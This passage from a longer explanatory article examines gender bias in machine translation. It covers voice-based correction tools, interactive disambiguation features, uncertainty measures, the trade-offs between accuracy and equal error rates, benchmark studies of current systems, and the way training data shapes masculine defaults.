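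Conti and colleagues chose these systems because their training data is public, but they are not the newest, and newer speech models may work differently. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues compared several designs and found that some retain more information about the speaker's gender than others. Those that retain more also tend to get the speaker's gender right more often.

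HGAST, a tool released in September 2026, uses the speaker's voice to correct the output of translation systems that don't take it into account. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Indore built it for translations from spoken English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati, where verbs can show the speaker's gender. In Hindi, "I went" ends in *gaya* for a man and *gayi* for a woman. Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026) reports that HGAST estimates the speaker's gender from the voice, works out which verb form the sentence needs, has a language model make the substitution from verified words, and checks that the meaning and grammar are otherwise unchanged. The underlying translator doesn't need to be retrained. According to Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026), accuracy for female speakers was up to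 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi.

Those figures are impressive, but a system that infers gender from a voice is still guessing, even if it guesses more accurately. Its mistakes also affect some people more than others. Conti and colleagues showed that voices improve accuracy, but they do not recommend relying on them. They argue that doing so risks treating gender as a biological fact that one can hear, and could harm speakers whose voices don't fit expectations. HGAST might misgender a transgender woman with a deep voice every time she spoke, whereas a random guess would be right about half the time. Its average accuracy for women could still be high, because people like her are a small part of that average.

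Letting speakers override the machine's guess is one way to keep most of the benefit. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) describes a translator from English into Spanish and Italian with three settings. "Auto" picks the gendered form from the speaker's voice, while "Masculine" and "Feminine" let the speaker choose the form regardless of voice. The system averaged over 90% accuracy on a standard test, though its developers agree that voices are an unreliable guide for transgender people and children. It also has no setting for people who want neither form.

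A speaker's voice also doesn't help determine the gender of the other people in a text. Měchura distinguishes the speaker, the listener and bystanders, meaning anyone else the text mentions. A recording of "This is my new doctor" gives a clue about the patient's gender, but a translator into German needs to know the doctor's.

### Several translations, or a question

The fourth premise, that the translator returns only one translation, is a design decision, not a fact about language. Google began to relax it in 2018. The company acknowledged that its translations from Turkish had until then followed the same stereotype about doctors and nurses as those from Finnish. When it launched the change, it explained that "o bir doktor" now produced both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". The first version covered Turkish sentences translated into English and single English words translated into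 French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. It did not cover non-binary gender.

The feature still exists. According to Google's help page, it works for single words in several languages and, in fewer languages, for short phrases and sentences that mention a person. The two versions appear in alphabetical order of their labels, so in English "feminine" comes before "masculine", whichever is more likely. The feature supported Finnish by 2022, but the February 2025 test with the Finnish doctor and nurse produced only one translation. The feature may not have been able to handle that test's two sentences about two people.

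A pair of translations, one labeled "feminine" and the other "masculine", also becomes confusing when the sentence involves several people. In Měchura's example, "How do you like your new teacher?", the user may not know whether the label refers to the teacher, the student or the person asking.

The number of translations is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a text mentions n people of unknown gender and the target language has two forms for each. There are two versions for the first person, each of these splits into two for the second person, and so on, which gives

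2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ

translations. Three people give 8, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. If the details have different numbers of forms, the numbers multiply in the same way. The doctor's sentence has two genders and three ways to say "your", hence six translations. No one wants to read through a thousand versions of a news report to find the right one.

Questions scale much better than lists. Each answer about one person's gender halves the number of remaining versions, so ten answers are enough to pick one translation out of 1,024. Měchura built a tool called Fairslator on this principle. It doesn't translate anything itself but takes the output of DeepL, Google Translate or Microsoft Translator and corrects it. If DeepL had returned "Ich bin Ihr neuer Arzt" for the doctor's sentence, the procedure would be:

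1. **Detect.** A parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on each other, analyzes the English and the German. Hand-written rules then look for a speaker, a listener or a bystander whose gender, number or formality shows in the translation but not in the original. Fairslator records each result in a short code. For the speaker here, the code would be "sm|sf : sm", meaning that a single man and a single woman are both possible and that the translation currently has a man.
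2. **Ask.** The user sees the translation with menus in everyday language. "Who is saying it?" offers "a man" and "a woman", and "Who are you saying it to?" offers one person or several, with a further choice between casual and polite. For a bystander, the question repeats the noun from the original, so it is clear who is meant.
3. **Re-inflect.** If the user chooses "a woman", Fairslator replaces *Arzt* with *Ärztin* and then changes every word that has to agree with it. *Neuer* becomes *neue* and *Ihr* becomes *Ihre*, which gives "Ich bin Ihre neue Ärztin."

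The last step can be complicated, because one word may depend on two answers. In Měchura's Czech example, "your new doctor" is first translated as *tvůj nový lékař*, with a male doctor and a listener addressed casually. If the user chooses formal address and a female doctor, *tvůj* first becomes *váš* and then *vaše*. HGAST makes similar repairs to verbs. Its main difference from Fairslator is that it gets its information from the voice instead of the user.

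Měchura called this approach the most effective and reliable yet invented, while admitting in a footnote that no systematic tests had been done. Its coverage is clearly broader, since it handles adjectives, verbs and "you" as well as job titles. Writing the rules for a language pair took one person less than ten days. But Fairslator assumes that "I" and "you" refer to the same people throughout a text, so it can't track them correctly in a dialogue. It also can't handle a speaker who switches between "I" and "we", and it doesn't ask about ambiguous words such as "river".

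DeepL took a narrower approach at the time. For some languages, it had a menu with a formal and an informal tone, which would determine whether the doctor says *Ihr*. As of 2022, the menu didn't let users specify whether they were addressing one person or several, or cover gender. It also appeared unnecessarily for French sentences with *tu*, which are already informal. DeepL correctly translated these into German with *du*, and the menu had no effect.

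In March 2025 DeepL added Clarify, a feature much closer to Fairslator. The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025) reported that it asks users about unclear passages in their text. DeepL's staff gave the translation of "doctor" into German as an example of an assumption the software could point out. When they sorted a collection of possible questions, many were about gender, some about formality and others about words with several meanings, which Fairslator does not cover. Clarify is limited in other ways. At launch, DeepL's *Context matters! Introducing Clarify, your on-demand translation expert* presented it as a feature for paying Pro subscribers, and the product page, DeepL's *Clarify*, describes it as working between English and German.

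Google has moved in the same direction, but leaves more to the user. Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*, announced that the Translate app in the United States and India would offer alternative translations, with an "understand" button for an explanation and an "ask" button for further questions. The announcement's example is an idiom, "It's raining cats and dogs." PhoneArena's *This Google Translate upgrade could make languages way less awkward* examined an unreleased version in which the alternatives also seemed to cover the listener's gender and the level of formality. Users can now ask about a translation if they suspect it contains a guess, but they have no reason to ask if they don't suspect one, so it matters whether the software can detect when it is guessing.

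### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

A sensible translator would be confident about a person's gender when the text identifies it and unsure when it doesn't, and could then ask when unsure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) tests whether translation models are confident and unsure in the right cases. It uses sets of three English sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The mechanic called to inform someone that he had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she" or "they". "He" and "she" identify the mechanic's gender, while "they" leaves it open.

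For each sentence, they drew 128 random translations from the model and measured how much these differed in meaning. Their main measure was

H = average over y of [−log (average over y′ of S(y, y′))]

where y and y′ are translations drawn from the model and S is their similarity, from 0 for unrelated sentences to 1 for identical ones. If all 128 translations are the same, every similarity is 1 and H is 0. The more varied they are, the higher H gets. To compare clear sentences with ambiguous ones, Staliūnaitė and colleagues calculated

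ΔH = (H for clear − H for ambiguous) ÷ ½(H for clear + H for ambiguous)

A model that is less sure about ambiguous sentences, as it should be, has a negative ΔH. The researchers tested two widely used neural translators, OPUS-MT and M2M100, and a version of OPUS-MT they had modified to reduce gender bias. ΔH was positive for all three when translating into Spanish and French, meaning that the translations varied less when the gender was ambiguous than when it was clear. For Spanish, OPUS-MT averaged 1.23 for clear sentences and 1.12 for ambiguous ones, and its ΔH was 0.09. All three models had a negative ΔH for Ukrainian, and two of the three did for Russian.

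The mechanic shows what can go wrong. These are the results for the unmodified OPUS-MT:

| English pronoun | Feminine mechanics in 128 Spanish translations | H, Spanish | Feminine mechanics in 128 Ukrainian translations | H, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.41 |
| she | 43 | 1.64 | 72 | 2.75 |
| they | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 2.38 |

The model's translations varied for the mechanic called "she", whose gender is clear, but were all masculine for the mechanic called "they", whose gender is unknown. If a developer had set the model to request clarification whenever its translations varied a lot, it would have done so for the woman and translated the other mechanic as a man without asking.

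The better results for Ukrainian deserve some caution, because H measures all differences in meaning, not just differences in gender. In the Ukrainian translations with "they", H was 2.38 although every mechanic was masculine, so the variation must have come from something else. A negative ΔH therefore doesn't prove that a model has detected an ambiguity about gender. The modification also didn't make the gender vary where it was ambiguous. It made the mechanic feminine in all 128 Ukrainian translations with "she", which is correct, but also in all of those with "they".

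Both models are small by current standards, and the study didn't include LLMs, which may be better at recognizing ambiguity. A translator can also detect ambiguity without relying on the model's confidence, as Fairslator does with rules based only on grammar. For example, "I am a" followed by a job title is ambiguous when translated into German. Such rules find only the patterns that someone has written down, but the patterns for gender and forms of address are fairly regular.

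### When nobody can answer

Even a translator that recognizes every ambiguity needs someone to ask, and the reader of a foreign news story usually can't answer. A company that automatically translates thousands of customer reviews can't consult each customer, and the author of an old letter may be dead. A written translation can still give both versions or note that the original doesn't specify the person's gender, though neither is practical in a subtitle shown for two seconds.

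Guessing is even harder to avoid in live speech. Google now offers a test version of a service that translates conversations into the user's headphones as people talk. Suppose someone says "My doctor called this morning" and the listener needs it in German. The service can't tell the doctor's gender from the speaker's voice, asking would interrupt the conversation, and the listener can't hear two versions at once. It could avoid gender with "Die Arztpraxis hat heute Morgen angerufen" ("The doctor's office called this morning"), but then the caller could have been the receptionist. To say that the doctor called, it has to choose between *Arzt* (male) and *Ärztin* (female).

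## Which guess would be fair

An interpreter who can't ask and has no time for a neutral wording has to say *Arzt* or *Ärztin*. The doctor's gender isn't in the sentence, but over many sentences some ways of guessing are fairer than others. People may take a fair translator to be one that is right as often as possible, uses each gender as often as it occurs in the world, or misgenders men and women at the same rate.

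### The arithmetic of guessing

Let p be the share of men among the doctors that a set of texts refers to, and let q be the probability that the translator writes the masculine. Without a cue, q is the same whether the doctor is a man or a woman. The translator is right if it writes the masculine for a man, with probability pq, or the feminine for a woman, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Its accuracy is therefore

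A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

It misgenders men at rate 1 − q and women at rate q. For 100 doctors, of whom 70 are men, the results are:

| Policy | Accuracy | Men misgendered | Women misgendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine (q = 1) | 70% | 0 of 70 | 30 of 30 |
| Masculine 70% of the time (q = 0.7) | 58% | 21 of 70 | 21 of 30 |
| Coin toss (q = 0.5) | 50% | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 |

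The second form of the equation shows why the first policy is the most accurate. When p is above 0.5, 2p − 1 is positive, so accuracy rises with q and is highest at q = 1. Similarly, someone betting on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time should bet on heads every time. But under this policy, every error falls on a woman.

Matching the real frequencies (q = p) misgenders 21 men and 21 women. The numbers are equal for any p, because misgendered men make up p(1 − q) of all doctors and misgendered women make up (1 − p)q, and these shares are the same when q = p. But each woman still has a 70% chance of being misgendered and each man only 30%, so someone who asks for "equal errors" has to say whether they mean equal numbers or equal rates. Only the coin toss makes the rates equal, and it makes 20 more errors than always writing the masculine.

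Misgendering a woman doctor may do more harm than misgendering a man, since it repeats an old prejudice, but that doesn't justify a coin toss. If it does w times as much harm, the total harm is proportional to p(1 − q) + w(1 − p)q, which is lowest at q = 1 (always masculine) if w is below 7/3 and at q = 0 (always feminine) if w is above it. No value of w favors a coin toss. The case for the coin has to rest on equality being valuable in itself, even if it leads to more errors.

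When p is 0.5, a q of 0.5 meets all three standards, because every q gives 50% accuracy and q = 0.5 also matches the world and makes the error rates equal. At any other p, the most accurate q is 0 or 1, the matching q is p, and the q that makes the error rates equal is 0.5. This conflict arises only when there is no decisive cue. If the text uses "she" for every woman and "he" for every man, a translator that follows the pronouns meets all three standards whatever p is.

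Pooling different jobs can hide the conflict. Suppose 100 nurses, 70 of them women, are added to the 100 doctors, and the translator makes all doctors masculine and all nurses feminine. Half of the 200 people are men, and half of the translations are masculine. The translator misgenders 30 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women, and its 70% accuracy is the highest possible from job titles alone. So a translator that always writes "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse" can meet all three standards in the totals, even though every woman it misgenders is a doctor and every man it misgenders is a nurse. Fairness therefore has to be tested separately for each occupation.

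### Google Translate in 2018 and 2020

In an early test, *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018), Prates, Avelar and Lamb put 1,019 American job titles into simple sentences in 12 languages, such as the Turkish for "he/she is an engineer", and had Google Translate turn them into English. They accepted that the pronouns might not be split 50:50, but held that translations should not exaggerate men's share of a job. Female pronouns appeared in 11.76% of the translations, while women's average share of the US occupations was 35.94%.

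That comparison somewhat overstates the gap. About 59% of the translations had a male pronoun, 16% had a neutral one, and some had none that the researchers could identify. Counting only "he" and "she", the female share was about 17%, still less than half of women's share of the jobs.

The source language made a large difference. From Japanese, Google Translate produced no female pronouns. From Finnish, it produced 34% female and 57% male pronouns, so the female share of gendered pronouns was slightly above women's share of the jobs. But female pronouns significantly outnumbered male ones for healthcare jobs, and the reverse was true in science and engineering. The Finnish total was about right for the same reason as the total for the doctors and nurses above.

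In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) translated sentences with 742 Hungarian job titles into English in April 2020. They left out titles that reveal a gender, such as *színésznő* ("actress"). Prates and colleagues had been less careful, because their Hungarian example for "nurse", *ápolónő*, ends in the word for "woman".

Farkas and Németh also noticed a problem with comparing Google Translate directly to employment figures. It gave the same translation every time, so it couldn't write "she" 60% of the time for a job in which 60% of workers were women. They compared it instead with an ideal translator that always picks the majority gender, which is the accuracy standard. Their score was

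B = (Eₜ − E₀) ÷ E₀

where Eₜ is the percentage of workers whom the chosen pronoun doesn't fit and E₀ is the lowest percentage that any fixed choice could achieve. In Hungary, 73% of statisticians were women, but Google Translate wrote "he", so B was (73 − 27) ÷ 27, or 1.7. A translator that picks the majority gender scores 0.

By this standard, Google Translate wrongly chose "he" for 67% of the jobs in which most workers were women, and "she" for 14% of those in which most were men. Overall, it chose the wrong pronoun for 35% of jobs according to Hungarian figures, and for 44% of job categories according to American ones. It isn't obvious which country's figures to use, since a Hungarian text can be about either country.

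Farkas and Németh also surveyed 1,000 Hungarians about how masculine or feminine 100 of the jobs seemed. Google Translate's output differed from the respondents' views on 20% of these jobs and from Hungarian employment figures on 30%, so it matched people's perceptions more closely than actual employment. Only a fifth of respondents said they had based their answers on the actual numbers of men and women in the jobs.

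### Six systems and 436 occupations

Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, replaced the template sentences with short texts. They first searched more than 250,000 real texts for workers whose gender wasn't clear, but found examples for only 43 of the 436 occupations in the standard international classification. So they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write stories, news reports, conversations, statements and presentations. Experts in gender studies, social policy and sociology removed any that weren't fluent or that revealed the worker's gender. The collection, GAMBIT, has 9,805 English texts, about 22 for each occupation.

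Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the six, then labeled the gender of each job title in the translations. On separate texts with known answers, it identified both the job and the gender correctly 98.3% of the time in French and 99.5% in Greek, so labeling errors can't explain much of the result.

The researchers' measure is called GRAPE, for Gender Ratio Probabilities. If s is the share of translations in one gender and r is the share in the reference distribution, then

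GRAPE = (s − r) ÷ r

A score of 0 means the system uses that gender as often as it appears in the reference, 1 means twice as often, and −1 means never. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used two reference distributions. The first is half men and half women, which is the same as equal error rates when there is no gender cue. The second is the actual share of each gender in French or Greek jobs. The table converts the first set of scores into percentages of masculine translations and gives the second as GRAPE scores for the masculine.

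| System | Masculine in French | GRAPE against French jobs | Masculine in Greek | GRAPE against Greek jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, 600 million parameters | 96.0% | 0.88 | 95.5% | 0.67 |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters | 83.0% | 0.63 | 79.0% | 0.38 |
| M2M100 | 97.0% | 0.90 | 97.5% | 0.71 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 93.0% | 0.82 | 89.0% | 0.56 |
| Google Translate | 96.0% | 0.89 | 98.5% | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.5% | 0.83 | 96.0% | 0.67 |

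The percentages exclude translations that left the gender unspecified, which were fewer than 15% on average. The Claude model dates from October 2024, and the Google Translate results are from before Google Translate moved to Gemini.

On average, a system gave 374 of the 436 occupations one gender in more than 80% of the texts, and 293 of them one gender in every text. Only about 30 were masculine in between 30% and 70% of the texts. Decoding can turn even a slight preference for one gender into a fixed choice.

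The exceptions to the masculine default were mostly stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse, midwife and cleaning supervisor. The systems used the masculine for high school teachers and visual artists, jobs people tend to see as neither masculine nor feminine. This pattern weakens the defense that the masculine is the ordinary generic form in French and Greek and doesn't imply a man. A translator following that convention consistently would use it for nurses too.

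The systems fail most clearly on French secretaries. In 2023, more than 90% of people in the French category "administrative and specialised secretaries" were women, yet most of the systems used the masculine form more than 80% of the time. If 10% of secretaries are men (p = 0.1) and a system uses the masculine 80% of the time (q = 0.8), its accuracy is 0.08 + 0.18, or 26%. Always using the feminine would have been right at least 90% of the time.

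None of the six systems met any of the three standards overall. They wrote the masculine in 79% to 98.5% of cases, so their error rates would be far from equal, and they used it well above men's share of the jobs. They also fell short on accuracy. The scores imply that men's average share across the French occupations was about 51%, so always writing the masculine would be right only about that often. Picking the majority gender in each occupation would be right more often. The systems did this for miners and midwives but not for secretaries.

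These accuracy figures assume that the people in the texts resemble the workforce. Nobody can check that assumption because Claude invented the texts, and real texts might mention a different mix of people. Workforce figures can still contradict a familiar guess. Menis–Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) report in *Gender bias in machine learning* that women now outnumber men among doctors in Europe. If the same is true of the doctors a text refers to, the most accurate guess for "Hän on lääkäri" is "She is a doctor."

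### Newer models

The more recent *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) used GRAPE to test 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Google Translate. All 15 translated 1,827 Basque sentences about people at work into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French. The paper compared the results with employment figures for the Basque Country from July 2025. All of the systems favored masculine forms.

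The worst case was "housekeeper", with a masculine GRAPE score of 23.4 in Spanish. Men make up 3.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, the reference share, so this score means about 85% of the translations were masculine. The score for "tailor" was only 12.4, but men's share there is 7.3%, so about 98% of the translations were masculine. GRAPE scores grow very large when the reference share is small, so comparing occupations requires converting the scores to percentages first.

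Murillo and colleagues also measured whether feminine translations became more common as women's share of a job rose. Among the newest models, the correlation for Spanish was 0.49 for GPT-5, the highest of any system, and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule out a bias toward masculine forms, because a system could use feminine forms more often for jobs with a higher share of women and still use too many masculine forms for every job.

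Smaller models in other 2026 studies also use the masculine more often. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Llama 2 and TowerBase used it about 85% of the time when there was no gender cue, while TowerInstruct, a version trained to follow instructions, used the feminine about 25% of the time. *ConGA* (2026) likewise found that two models translated people of unclear gender as masculine far more often than feminine.

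Systems rarely overused the feminine in the Basque test. Only ten results had a feminine GRAPE score above 1, and most came from mistranslations or ambiguous words. One system, for example, translated *ertzain*, a Basque police officer, as *la Ertzaintza*, a feminine noun for the police force. A developer can make a system favor the feminine, though, as with the modified OPUS-MT that Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested on the mechanic called "they".

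LLMs do overrepresent women in some other tasks. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had ten LLMs write stories about people in 106 occupations. At least 80% of the characters were female in 35 of those occupations, while at least 80% were male in only five. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found a modest overrepresentation of women among the fictional workers that LLMs described, including engineers and software developers.

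Models from 2026 differ in whether they lean towards guessing that a writer is a boy or a girl. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), Bolzoni and Capraro gave ten LLMs phrases that a child might write, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!", and asked for the writer's name, age and gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed about 31% of the stereotypically feminine phrases to boys but only 1% of the masculine ones to girls. Mistral Small 4 attributed 16% of the feminine phrases to boys and 39% of the masculine ones to girls.

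Five of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference between boys and girls. But GPT-5.5 still followed the stereotype about 90% of the time in both directions, so it treated the sexes equally in much the same way as the translator with the doctors and nurses. These tests didn't involve translation, and the results for stories show that a model's lean in one task reveals little about its lean in another. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, so the Basque results don't establish how translators in late 2026 guess.

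### The bias dilemma

Choosing between equal shares and real frequencies raises a more general question, whether a system should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, call these aims descriptive accuracy and normative correctness. They compare a language model to a camera. A camera that blurred out every immoral act would produce less objectionable pictures, but nobody could use it to identify a thief. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

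1. A language model is useful partly because it accurately reflects how people use words.
2. People use words in sexist and racist ways.
3. So an accurate model will give some biased output because it is accurate.
4. Removing the bias makes the model less accurate and can hide useful information, including evidence of the bias itself.
5. Keeping the bias spreads it to more people, whose writing may then train later models.
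6. So both choices have a moral cost.

The dilemma arises only if the bias results from accuracy. Deery and Bailey used Google Translate to translate "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back into English, and the result called John's brother "she". That output is both biased and wrong, so correcting it doesn't make the translation less accurate.

Deery and Bailey were responding to a debate about the third step. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that large language models don't accurately reflect how people use language, because the web texts they learn from underrepresent marginalized people. If so, nobody can defend a model's bias as accurate. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg answered that reflecting how people use language in the training texts is at least as valid an aim as reflecting how someone thinks the world should be. Deery and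 Bailey accept that poor sampling is a problem but reply that better sampling would not remove the dilemma. Even a model trained on everything anyone had ever said would associate "nurse" with "she" if people talked as though most nurses were women.

Their reply is convincing about language models in general, but less so about translators that have to guess, because of the fourth step. Someone who reads "He is a doctor" learns nothing about how often people call doctors "he". A researcher can study that in the model or its training texts, and Deery and Bailey recommend leaving the model alone and correcting its output where necessary. They see little room for such corrections when the source is sexist, as in "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave", because a corrected translation would misreport the source. But when the source doesn't specify a gender, changing the translator's guess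 doesn't misreport anything.

### The girl and her partner

"The girl met her partner" is a harder test because the stereotype is usually true. French has *son partenaire* for a man and *sa partenaire* for a woman. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 such partners are men. Always writing the masculine misgenders the 100 women, matching the frequencies misgenders 90 men and 90 women, and a coin toss misgenders 500 people. The coin toss gives men and women equal error rates, but it makes 400 more errors than always writing the masculine. For the 100 doctors, the increase was 20, or 200 per thousand. Few people would accept so many extra errors here, but if the translator always writes the masculine, every girl with a girlfriend appears to have a boyfriend.

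In the 2024 results that Savoldi and colleagues collected for a nearly identical sentence, the systems made the boy's partner masculine nearly as often as the girl's. Readers therefore learn almost nothing about the partner from the masculine form, and removing it would lose almost no information. This undermines one side of the dilemma that the sentence seems to pose, which is Deery and Bailey's: the masculine gives readers information that is probably true, but repeating it in every translation makes same-sex couples disappear.

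A better system might give nearly all the girls boyfriends and nearly all the boys girlfriends, and it would be right about most couples. That would seem to bring back the dilemma, but a reader who sees a neutral wording can still infer that the girl's partner is probably a man, and will know that this is only an inference. The neutral wording leaves out only the machine's guess, since the English sentence never gave the partner's gender.

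French *sa moitié* ("her other half") can refer to a man or a woman, but it is more casual than "partner" and would be wrong if the girl was meeting her tennis doubles partner.

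## What translators learn from internet text

A translation system that makes a girl's partner male in French by default probably learned to do so from its training text, since no programmer wrote a rule requiring it.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the data a translator was trained on. Conti and colleagues note that developers of recent speech translators typically train them on huge datasets without documenting what is in them. Explanations of how a commercial translator acquired its defaults are therefore mostly inferences from public collections of similar text.

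### Where the text comes from

Parallel text is expensive to produce, so developers collect it from institutions that already translate. Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, is a standard source, and the European Commission publishes its translated legislation. For languages that no parliament uses, developers often turn to religious text. The JW300 collection, for example, comes from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses and has 417 language labels. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) found that 48 of these labels name sign languages, although the files contain written text in other languages, mostly English or Spanish. Film subtitles and TED talks are closer to conversation, and people in them often talk about themselves.

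The largest source is the web. Common Crawl is a project that saves copies of web pages for anyone to use. To find parallel text in it, software turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pairs sentences from different languages when their numbers are close. Most of the text LLMs learn from doesn't need to be paired.

Much of that text is English. Kreutzer and colleagues report that English makes up 43% of the sentences in OSCAR, a collection based on a November 2018 crawl, and 36% of those in mC4, which Google researchers built from 71 crawls. English and seven other European languages account for over 63% of mC4. The companies behind today's leading LLMs may train on a different mix.

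### Who speaks and who is mentioned

In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way matched Europarl sentences to the politicians who had spoken them. In the ten language pairs they used, women had spoken 32% to 33% of the sentences. The share depends somewhat on the original language. *Personalized Machine Translation* (2016) found that, in English–French pairs, women had spoken 31% of the sentences first spoken in English and 37% of those first spoken in French.

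These shares affect how a system translates adjectives. The English sentence "I am happy" is paired with the French *heureux* when a man says it and *heureuse* when a woman does. A system that doesn't know who is speaking can learn only that *heureux* is the more common translation. The system that Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained on Europarl produced *heureux* for a woman.

They then trained another system on the same sentences, with the speaker's gender added as a tag at the start of each English sentence. They scored both systems with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. The tag raised the score for French translations of women's first-person sentences from 37.3 to 38.6, and for men's from 39.0 to 39.7. One would expect a larger gain for women if the untagged system had been defaulting to the masculine. But BLEU scores also depend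 on other word choices, and the experiment didn't test whether the default changed with women's share of the training sentences. Even with the tag, the system used the masculine form of "embarrassed" for one woman.

Speaker counts leave out people whom a text only mentions. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a 2021 review by Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, cites a search of English texts that found 155 phrases such as "lady doctor" and only 14 that marked a doctor as male. Writers tend to specify a doctor's gender when they think readers would otherwise assume a man, so the difference doesn't mean the texts mentioned more women. In English texts paired with German translations, "lady doctor" would then be matched with *Ärztin*, and "doctor" alone mostly with *Arzt*. A system could learn from this to use *Arzt* for a doctor of unspecified gender, though the search didn't test any translation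 systems.

Conti and colleagues compared training text with output more directly. They trained their systems on MuST-C, a collection of translated TED talks. For the words they studied, all referring to the speaker, the masculine form averaged 68% to 72% of occurrences. The more accurate system often departed from these frequencies. Of the 197 feminine words it produced in Spanish, 173 were rarer in the training text than their masculine counterparts. Conti and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general bias toward masculine forms rather than a separate frequency for each word.

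Those counts don't quite establish the conclusion. The masculine form was more common in about nine out of ten of the Spanish cases, so almost any feminine word the system produced would have been the rarer form. The system also had audio of the speaker, which could have overridden any frequencies it had memorized. The Italian word for "become" is better evidence. The masculine *diventato* made up only 57% of the occurrences of *diventato* and *diventata* in the training text, but without the audio the model gave it a probability of 0.85. Something more general than the frequencies of that one word's forms must have raised the probability.

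### Old, formal and edited text

Texts also preserve the conventions of their time. A system trained on older German texts, for example, will default to the masculine *Arzt* for any doctor, even if many writers no longer do. This is plausible, but testing it would require training otherwise identical systems on older and newer texts.

The problem may be worse for languages with little presence online. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a carefully checked collection of 915 million words of Yiddish. About 79% of the words come from digitized books, most of them from the last 100 years. The Yiddish in these books is much better than most of what automatic crawls find, but favoring clean text also means using older text, which reflects whatever its writers assumed about men and women.

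Formal language is overrepresented too. Europarl consists of formal speech, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues point out that it has few sentences with "I", so it gives a system few examples of how people talk about themselves. Filters can also remove casual language. The makers of mC4 kept only pages with at least three lines of 200 characters or more and dropped pages containing words from a list of "bad words". Both rules would exclude a page of short, rude messages between friends but keep a page of legislation. Katz and colleagues, however, included two Yiddish discussion forums, which contribute about 19% of the words in their data.

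Subtitles make up for some of this, but a subtitle file normally contains the words and their timing, not the speaker's name or gender. A translator may render "I'm tired" with the feminine *fatiguée* because the speaker on screen is a woman, but a system that learns from the text alone can't connect that choice to her gender.

Official rules can also keep some forms out of edited text. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues note that the Real Academia Española, which sets norms for Spanish, has rejected non-binary forms and defended the masculine as generic. Publishers who follow its advice won't print *niñe*, so that form will appear in training data mainly in less formal text.

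### Small languages, poor text

Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check 205 samples from five public collections, each sample covering one language or language pair. The volunteers usually read 100 lines per sample and marked whether each line was in the right language and, for parallel text, whether the two halves matched. In 87 of the samples, less than half of the text was usable, and 15 had no correct sentences.

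| Collection | Contents | Correct, each language counted equally | Correct, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | Parallel web pages, 2013–2020 | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl 7.1 | Parallel text from selected websites | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | Sentence pairs from Wikipedia | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | Single-language web pages, 2018 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | Single-language web pages, 71 crawls | 72% | 93% |

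The two averages differ because the big languages have better text. A developer who checks random sentences from mC4 will mostly see good English, Russian or Spanish and may never notice that much of the "Hawaiian" is Twi, a language of Ghana. The volunteers deliberately concentrated on the smallest languages, so the equal-weight figures don't describe a typical language in these collections.

Some errors in training data could make a translator invent facts. One mined pair matches an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. The sentences look alike but aren't translations of each other. A system trained on enough such pairs might learn to replace a foreign politician with a local one.

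To see whether poor text leads to poor translation, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their results with the performance of M2M124, a multilingual translator trained on two of these collections and similar data. Across 21 languages translated into English, translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct text, 0.66 with the amount of text, and 0.73 with the estimated number of correct sentences. These correlations fit well with the idea that bad text caused the bad translations, but they can't prove it because languages differ in many other ways.

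Cleaning the data is difficult when there is so little of it. Automatic language checks raised the share of Lingala pairs in the right languages from 8% to 80%, but threw away half of the good ones, leaving about 3,000 sentences.

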